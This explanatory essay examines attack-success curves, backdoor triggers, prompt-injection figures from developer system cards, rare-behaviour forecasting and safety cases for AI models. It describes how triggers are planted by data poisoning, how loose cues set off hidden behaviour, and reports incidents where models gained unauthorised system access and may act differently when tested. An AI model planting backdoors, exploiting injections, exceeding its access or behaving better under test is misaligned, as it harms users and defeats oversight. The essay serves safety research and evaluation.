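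These intermediate rates are also averages, so they need not indicate graceful degradation. Sivapiromrat and colleagues always took the model's most probable label, so one word either changed a text's label or did not, and the 43% is a share of texts. In Gemma 3 270M, the tag's vertical bar alone was enough to set off the backdoor. The 50% average could therefore combine a token that nearly always works with others that rarely do.

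*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger could set off backdoors in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

The choice of cue also affects how often a backdoor fires without its cue. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) trained a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on each of many candidate cues. Phrases that resembled formatted instructions controlled the planted behaviour most reliably. It appeared on 94–95% of inputs that contained them and 0–18% of inputs that did not. With short medical phrases, it appeared on 28–29% of inputs without the cue, even though the phrases were rare in ordinary text. Even at an 18% rate, a tester who could recognise the behaviour would have a 98% chance of seeing it at least once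 in 20 random attempts.

Whoever plants a trigger partly controls how exact it is. Haselhorst and colleagues included inputs that nearly matched the trigger in the training data for their backdoors, so that the models would learn not to respond to these inputs. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an adversary could use such extra training to make a trigger more exact. The loose triggers in their experiments are therefore weak evidence that a deliberately hidden one would be easy to find.

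### The curve from a model with a trigger

Suppose a trigger consists of three particular words in a fixed order, and a tester creates variants of each request by adding three words drawn at random from a list of 10,000. Each word has a one in 10,000 chance of being the right one for its position, so a variant contains the trigger with probability 10^(−12). The table compares this trigger with two looser ones. One works when any two of the three words appear in any order, and the other works when any one of them appears.

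| What sets off the behaviour | Chance per attempt | Expected failures in 10,000 attempts | Expected failures in ten million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three words in order | 10^(−12) | 0.00000001 | 0.00001 |
| Any two of the words | 1.8 × 10^(−7) | 0.0018 | 1.8 |
| Any one of the words | 9 × 10^(−4) | 9 | 9,000 |

If only the exact trigger works, the tester should expect all ten million attempts to be clean, with a one in 100,000 chance of seeing anything else. If the model also refuses everything without the trigger, ASR@N is zero throughout, and the tester can't fit a power law because the logarithm of zero is undefined. The tester would probably find the loosest trigger within a few thousand attempts.

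A real model would probably have ordinary weaknesses as well. The exact trigger then adds at most 10^(−12) to each request's single-attempt rate, p. The tester would record the same smooth curve as for a model without the backdoor, and could use it to forecast the results of ten times as many random attempts just as accurately. But adding the trigger's three words to any request could raise the failure rate to nearly 100%.

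The choice of three added words makes the test unusually favourable to the tester. The random alterations in the original Best-of-N experiments would almost never produce an unrelated phrase. Ordinary performance tests do not help either. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes small models trained to agree with a user's wrong suggestion when a short phrase comes first. Without the phrase, a working backdoor leaves their accuracy unchanged at about 88%, and a tester could find the phrase only by guessing it.

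### What a clean run rules out

Failure-free attempts do support a precise statistical claim. With a failure rate of q, the chance that n independent attempts all come back clean, (1 − q)^n, is close to e^(−qn) when q is small. Setting this equal to 5% gives qn = −ln(0.05), or almost exactly 3. After n clean attempts, a tester can therefore put a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about

3/n

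The bound is 3 in 10,000 for 10,000 attempts and 3 in ten million for ten million attempts. In the example with the exact trigger, the true rate of 10^(−12) is far below both bounds, so the statistics are correct.

The bound holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. If a tester ran ten million coding prompts on the first *Sleeper Agents* model, all giving the year as 2023, the result would bound the failure rate only for prompts that give that year. Once users' prompts began to give the year as 2024, the test would place no limit on how often the model failed.

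The bound remains useful if the inputs change modestly between testing and use. If no input is more than R times as likely in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most R times the rate in testing, so the bound becomes 3R/n. With R = 10 and ten million clean attempts, the bound is 3 in a million. But suppose the exact trigger has a probability of 10^(−12) in testing but appears in one real prompt in a thousand. Then R is at least a billion and the formula gives at least 300, which is useless because no probability can exceed 1.

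The number of requests also limits the claim. If a tester made 10,000 attempts on each of 159 requests and none broke the model's safety, the 1.59 million attempts could put the average failure rate for those requests below about 2 in a million. For any one request, the bound would be 3 in 10,000. For new requests from the same source, the relevant n is 159, the number of requests sampled, so the model might still fail on up to 3/159 of them, or 1.9%, within 10,000 attempts each.

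An attempts curve depends on both the model and how the inputs are chosen. Even for a single request, the chance p that an attempt succeeds can change with the method used to make variants. Attackers who adapt to a defence can succeed more often than a developer forecasts from random attempts.

### Whether planted triggers are too artificial

Defenders of the smooth curves can reply that nobody trains an ordinary model to hide a trigger. The failures that remain after refusal training may not depend on one exact input, as a password does. In the five open models that Biroli measured, risk was often patchy, but testing random variants still revealed it.

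*Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic's follow-up to the original paper, cautions that its work on planted examples provides little information about what deceptive models would look like if they arose naturally. Matsuoka finds no evidence that deployed models have become deceptive without anyone planting the behaviour.

Someone other than the developer could plant a trigger, though. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to make models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish in response to a cue. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. They did not show that such a backdoor would survive a realistic programme of safety training, and the language-switching backdoors they planted during pretraining did not survive later fine-tuning. Their experiments suggest that planting a trigger is easy, but don't show how many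 planted triggers would reach a finished product.

Cues that nobody meant to create are more telling. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied models that misbehave widely after training on one narrow kind of bad example. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to standard test questions were misaligned. The figure was 25% when a system prompt told the model to write its answers as Python strings, a format that resembled the insecure training data. If a question had exactly these rates, ten answers to it would include at least one misaligned answer at most 4% of the time without the instruction and 94% of the time with it.

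In another experiment, GPT-4o was trained on data that was 20% poisonous fish recipes and 80% harmless recipes without fish. It then gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but gave them 1–9% of the time on three versions of those questions with a fishing or maritime theme. Random misspellings would not turn a general question into one about fishing, but many real users might ask one.

Instructions that only resemble a trigger can also activate the hidden behavior. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to adopt the persona of Hitler when given an instruction, which was meant to stop the persona from appearing elsewhere. The trained models gave Hitler's name as their own nearly every time with the instruction and rarely or never without it. Loosely similar instructions, including one with the opposite meaning, also brought the persona back, but the rates varied enormously between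 training runs. One harmless instruction about role-playing had no effect on some models but led another to give Hitler's name 90% of the time.

In the insecure-code experiment, a smooth average also hides abrupt changes on some individual questions. With the Python instruction, the average rate of misaligned answers rose steadily as the share of insecure code in training increased. On some questions, however, the rate rose and then fell, or misaligned answers appeared suddenly once the share passed a threshold. The researchers trained six models on each of three mixtures and concluded that noise did not explain the difference. These curves plot misalignment against the composition of the training data, so they are not evidence of a step between neighbouring prompts.

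These experiments only partly answer the objection. Dubiński and colleagues deliberately trained on harmful examples, and they describe their set-up as small-scale and artificial. When they gave a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code another 10,000 examples of good behaviour, the rate with the Python instruction fell to 0.41%, which was about ten times the rate without the instruction. Their cues were also broad enough that a varied set of test prompts might well include them, whereas it would be less likely to include a particular three-word phrase. The results show that conditional failures can arise without anyone designing a trigger, but they are not evidence that ordinary refusal training often produces triggers as exact as those in *Sleeper Agents*.

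The objection that planted triggers are artificial is a reasonable argument that hidden triggers are rare. But a smooth curve is not evidence that a model has none, because models with and without an exact trigger produce practically the same curve. To rule triggers out, a developer needs other evidence, such as records of the training data or measurements inside the model.

Measurements of a model's internal activity have had some success in detecting planted triggers. Given one prompt that would set off the bad behaviour and one that would not, Anthropic's simple detectors identified the triggering prompt more than 99% of the time. The detectors use the model's activity as it processes a prompt, so they can flag a trigger when it arrives but cannot find one beforehand.

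Bullwinkel and colleagues search for the trigger itself by getting the model to reproduce memorised training examples and then testing phrases from them. Their scanner identified 36 of the 41 models that had a fixed-output backdoor and flagged none of the clean models. They designed it mainly for fixed phrases, so it is less likely to find a diffuse cue such as a maritime theme.

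## Attack curves in safety reports and safety cases

Developers mostly use attack curves to show how well a new model resists attack. They publish the figures in system cards, which describe their tests of a model. Anthropic's repeated-attempt figures concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that an AI agent will read while working for someone else. Instead of requests, these tests use scenarios, each consisting of one task and a harmful action that the attacker tries to induce.

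### What developers report

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, covers several tests with different numbers of attempts. One benchmark, from the security firm Gray Swan, has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks that had worked well across different models. The coding and computer-use tests instead use an automated attacker that Gray Swan trained on the test scenarios. The table adds figures that VentureBeat took from the February system card for Claude Opus 4.6.

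| Model and date of card | Test | Injection safeguards | One attempt (average) | At least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, 5 February | Computer use | Off | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| Opus 4.6, 5 February | Computer use | On | – | 57.1% after 200 |
| Fable 5.1, 1 September | Gray Swan benchmark | Off | 0.1% | 0.7% after 10, 1.0% after 15 |
| Fable 5.1, 1 September | Coding, older attacker | Off | 9.3% | 31 of 40 scenarios after 200 |
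| Fable 5.1, 1 September | Coding, older attacker | On | 2.1% | 18 of 40 after 200 |
| Fable 5.1, 1 September | Coding, stronger attacker | Off | 56.9% | 38 of 40 after 200 |
| Fable 5.1, 1 September | Coding, stronger attacker | On | 12.8% | 36 of 40 after 200 |
| Fable 5.1, 1 September | Computer use | Off or on | 0.07% | 2 of 14 after 200 |
| Fable 5.1, 1 September | Browser use | Off | 2.6% | 10 of 110 after 10 |
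| Fable 5.1, 1 September | Browser use | On | 0% | 0 of 110 after 10 |

The two right-hand columns can give very different impressions of a safeguard. Against the stronger coding attacker, the safeguards cut the average success rate per attempt by more than three quarters, but only reduced the number of scenarios broken from 38 to 36. Someone who saw only the per-attempt rates would greatly overestimate the protection against a persistent attacker.

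Repeated attempts also show how uneven the risk is. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the success rates of attacks on Opus 4.5 in an earlier Gray Swan benchmark as 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the later figures would be 38% and 99%. We would expect the shortfall at 100 attempts if some targets were much harder than others, as in the Best-of-N data.

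The Gray Swan figures for Fable 5.1 are much weaker evidence about the shape of a curve, because they come from only five successful attacks in 7,124 runs. The average success rate is 0.07%, and the rates after 10 and 15 attempts are almost exactly 10 and 15 times as high. Even if the five successes were independent, chance alone would leave the 15-attempt rate uncertain, anywhere from about 0.3% to 2.5%.

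The coding results also come from more than one model. When a classifier (a separate program that checks for dangerous content) flags a request to Fable 5.1, the older Claude Opus 4.8 can answer instead. Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the older attacker's requests and about 64% of the stronger attacker's, including every request that led to a successful attack. Anthropic could therefore change the whole curve by adjusting the classifier, without retraining Fable 5.1.

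Changes to a benchmark can matter as much as changes to a model. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives a 15-attempt success rate of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 when it was new. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, gives 4.8% for Opus 5, after the test had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks. The newer runs also included the fallback to older models, so the larger test may not explain the whole increase. The card describes Opus 5.5 as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test, a comparison that makes sense only if it uses the same version of each test for both models.

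VentureBeat compared safety documents from four companies in spring 2026 and found results for increasing numbers of attempts only in Anthropic's. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score, and Google had published no injection test for its Gemini 3 models. The one Gemini curve in the September card comes from Gray Swan's tests, in which attacks on Gemini 3.7 Flash had a success rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts.

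OpenAI's later figures are also averages. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that hidden instructions succeeded in 3.77% of attempts on GPT-5.6 Sol, and notes that this is not the probability of a breach in real use. Given that average, the success rate after 100 attempts could be anywhere from 3.77%, if the same few scenarios always break, to 98%, if every scenario has the same chance. OpenAI reports that its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of requests in tests of cyberattack jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These averages also don't show whether the failures are concentrated in a few requests or spread evenly.

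All of these figures are measured rather than extrapolated. Anthropic's September tests stop at 200 attempts, and the card reports the rates without fitting a law to them.

### Forecasting the worst input

A developer may test a model on a thousand inputs before releasing it to answer billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, proposes a method that uses the riskiest inputs in a small sample to forecast the riskiest one in a much larger set.

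They call each input a query, and its elicitation probability is the chance that one answer to that exact query shows the unwanted behaviour. This is the rate for a single variant, which a Best-of-N curve hides by averaging over many variants. A query can have a measurable elicitation probability even if no one has seen it produce a bad answer, because the researchers can often calculate the probability of a particular harmful text directly from the model.

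The forecast takes four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of every query in the sample.
2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line through the ten points and extend it to rarer queries.

The line depends on an assumption about the tail. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, the highest values in large samples tend towards one of three families of distributions under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family, for which the points in step 3 approach a straight line. This means that if only one query in n has a failure probability above Q(n), then −ln Q(n) is a power law in n. The formula resembles the Best-of-N law, but n counts different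 queries and Q(n) is the failure probability of a single bad query.

Here is an invented example in which −ln Q halves with each tenfold increase in queries, which is the same as taking the square root of Q:

| Queries n | Highest elicitation probability expected, Q(n) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 32% |

A tester with 1,000 queries would almost certainly see no bad answers from one answer to each, yet the probabilities already contain the warning.

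For the main test, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. A simpler method, which fits one distribution to all the scores instead of the ten highest, had larger errors. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method.

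The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of about 50, so a few forecasts must have been very poor. Many of the probabilities were tiny, however, because they were for one exact wording of the harmful answer. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers collected at least 100 answers per query and counted any that contained a key term. The average error fell to a factor of about 1.5, and in 75% of cases the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would work more than half the time.

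The total risk can be high even if no single query is dangerous, because small chances add up over many queries. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total, and their forecasts from samples of 1,000 were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

All the forecasts assume that future queries come from the same source as the test queries and that attackers do not adapt. The largest set used to check them was at most a thousand times the size of the sample, because checking forecasts for billions of queries would cost too much. The method also assumes that the worst queries lie on the line through the ten highest in the sample. An exact trigger would break that assumption, because results for queries without the trigger would not show that it exists.

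### A safety argument, line by line

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds of safety case for misuse, following a classification that Clymer and colleagues proposed in 2024. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model lacks the skill to do serious harm. If the model has that skill, the developer needs to argue instead that the safeguards keep the risk tolerably low. This is called a control case, and it is the kind in which attack curves belong.

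Suppose a developer builds one from these invented claims:

1. Testers made 1,000 attempts on each of 1,000 dangerous requests, and 1% of the requests broke.
2. The success rate follows the power law of Hughes and colleagues with an exponent of 0.10.
3. Attackers will make no more than a million attempts on any one request while the model is in service.
4. A success rate of up to 10% is tolerable.

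The law predicts a success rate of 9.9% after a million attempts, so the argument narrowly passes. The next table shows what happens if the exponent is slightly wrong. All three rows match the measured success rate of 1% after 1,000 attempts.

| Exponent | Requests broken after 100 attempts, out of 1,000 | Success rate after a million attempts | Attempts needed for a 10% success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
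| 0.10 | 3 | 9.9% | 1,020,000 |
| 0.15 | 1.5 | 20% | 102,000 |
| 0.20 | 0.7 | 31% | 32,000 |

An error of 0.05 in the exponent doubles the predicted success rate and cuts the safe number of attempts by a factor of ten. The test could hardly detect such an error, because the early part of the curve depends on whether one, two or three requests break within 100 attempts. Errors this large are realistic, since the measured exponent for Claude 3 Opus changed by 0.08 within the 2024 data.

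Even with the right exponent, the first claim is too uncertain to support the conclusion. Ten broken requests out of 1,000 are compatible with a true rate between about 0.5% and 1.8%, which puts the forecast for a million attempts between 7% and 13%. A better forecasting method would use the data more efficiently, but the argument would still extrapolate the curve by a factor of 1,000, whereas Hughes and colleagues checked their extrapolation over a factor of ten.

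The third claim depends on all attempts being equally strong, which the coding tests on Fable 5.1 contradict. Both attackers had 200 attempts per scenario, but the stronger one succeeded on 57% of its attempts and the older one on 9%. Also, if one attacker finds a successful prompt after 50,000 attempts and publishes it, everyone else needs only one attempt. The million attempts in the argument therefore have to be the combined total for all attackers.

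The developer can count those attempts only while attackers use its service. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* lists protecting the model's weights among the necessary measures, because someone who has the weights can bypass many of the other safeguards. They could also make as many attempts as their computers allow.

The fourth claim needs an account of how successful attacks lead to harm. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) models this. The developer first estimates the harm that would occur without the AI assistant and the harm that would occur with an unprotected one. It then uses tests of the safeguards to estimate how much of the harm from the unprotected assistant they would prevent. The result is the harm with the protected assistant minus the harm without any assistant.

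Suppose the expected harm is 100 units a year without the assistant and 150 with an unprotected one. The assistant adds 10 units if its safeguards deter 80% of the added misuse and 25 if they deter half, but someone still has to decide which of these increases is tolerable.

In this model, the safeguard tests measure how much time people would need to find a way past the safeguards. A developer can estimate this time from an attack curve if it limits the number of attempts per account. Suppose it blocks an account after 50 attempts, and a new account takes ten minutes to set up. For a 10% chance of success on a randomly chosen request, an attacker would need about 3,400 hours if the exponent is 0.10. That is nearly two years of full-time work, which might deter almost everyone. If the exponent is 0.20, the attacker would need 107 hours, or less than three weeks of full-time work. Attackers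 who automate account creation would need far less time in both cases.

### Measured limits and unknown attackers

The best argument for reporting attack curves is that reporting only the first attempt is more misleading. For Opus 4.5, that would give a success rate of 4.7% for an attack that succeeds 63% of the time when given 100 attempts. Comparing two models' curves is also useful for choosing between them or checking whether an update made a model easier to attack, provided both face the same attacker, scenarios and number of attempts.

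A developer can sometimes avoid extrapolation by limiting attackers to the number of attempts it tested. If it can stop an attacker after 200 attempts, the success rate measured at 200 is the relevant one, and the exponent no longer matters. Anthropic notes that repeated attempts make detection more likely and that real attackers usually know less about the system than the test attacker does. OpenAI applies stricter safeguards to accounts it considers higher risk, which can also limit persistent misuse.

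Blocking accounts works less well against prompt injection, because the attacker may not have one. An attacker can send the same hidden instruction to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarises them. For the developer, the attacker's one attempt then becomes a thousand, though these are far from independent because they all use the same text.

The main objection to the curves is that they describe only the attackers in the test, and nobody knows how those compare with future attackers. Willison (2026), a software developer, accepts that training has made prompt injection much harder. But he would not deploy a system in which an injection could cause irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed even after 6,000 failed attempts. With 6,000 failures, the 3/n bound on the success rate is 0.05%, but it applies only to attempts of the same kind.

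Anthropic similarly notes that fixed collections of attacks can give a false sense of security, so it also uses attackers that adapt. A trained attacker raises the measured success rate, but that rate is still a lower limit on what a better attacker could achieve. A high success rate is therefore strong evidence that a system is unsafe under the tested conditions. A control case needs evidence that the system is safe, and a low success rate is much weaker evidence of that.

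### When nobody is attacking

A model's propensities are its tendencies to behave in certain ways when no one is trying to make it misbehave. When a developer studies propensities, there are therefore no attack attempts to count or limit. The nearest equivalent is the number of situations in which the model could misbehave, and it can be hard to decide which situations to count.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how much an incident rate depends on which transcripts are counted. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. Anthropic found the first three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, or one incident per 47,000 transcripts. It later searched 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found four incidents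 of that severity in all, or one per 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, mostly because the wider search included a great many transcripts in which nothing similar could have happened.

Even the first rate would be a poor basis for a forecast. All four incidents happened in tests from the same outside partner, which had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had left them online. The number of future incidents may depend mainly on how often someone makes a similar mistake, and doubling the number of correctly isolated tests would not double the risk.

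Jones and colleagues applied their method to propensities. They had a model write 100,000 system prompts for ordinary jobs such as sales or medical assistance, then tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with these prompts on two-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 on questions where no prompt in the small sample used for forecasting had made the misaligned choice the more likely one. These forecasts are fairly good, but Jones and colleagues caution that answers to artificial multiple-choice questions might not match what a model does in open-ended work.

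A model may also behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, measurements inside the model linked its awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made. The card gives little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. If the model behaved better, a law fitted to the audit would predict too little misbehaviour in real use, and a larger audit would not correct the error.

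Developers' published arguments about propensities reflect these difficulties. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, citing experience from earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, a review of the current models' training, and an assessment of their behaviour. The report lists as a limitation that propensities could change suddenly with scale. In the September card, Anthropic adds that some behaviours are too rare for any feasible number of investigations to characterise well, and calls this an inherent limitation of behavioural tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise warns that not observing failures does not establish reliability across settings.

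Someone therefore has to weigh different kinds of evidence without a formula for combining them. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) says of Anthropic's decisions about its main risk categories, "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe." He thinks most of those decisions are good, but asks the company to say in advance what result would cross its threshold for biological risk. A developer could do this without a forecasting law by naming the test, the attacker or setting, and the failure rate that would stop a release.
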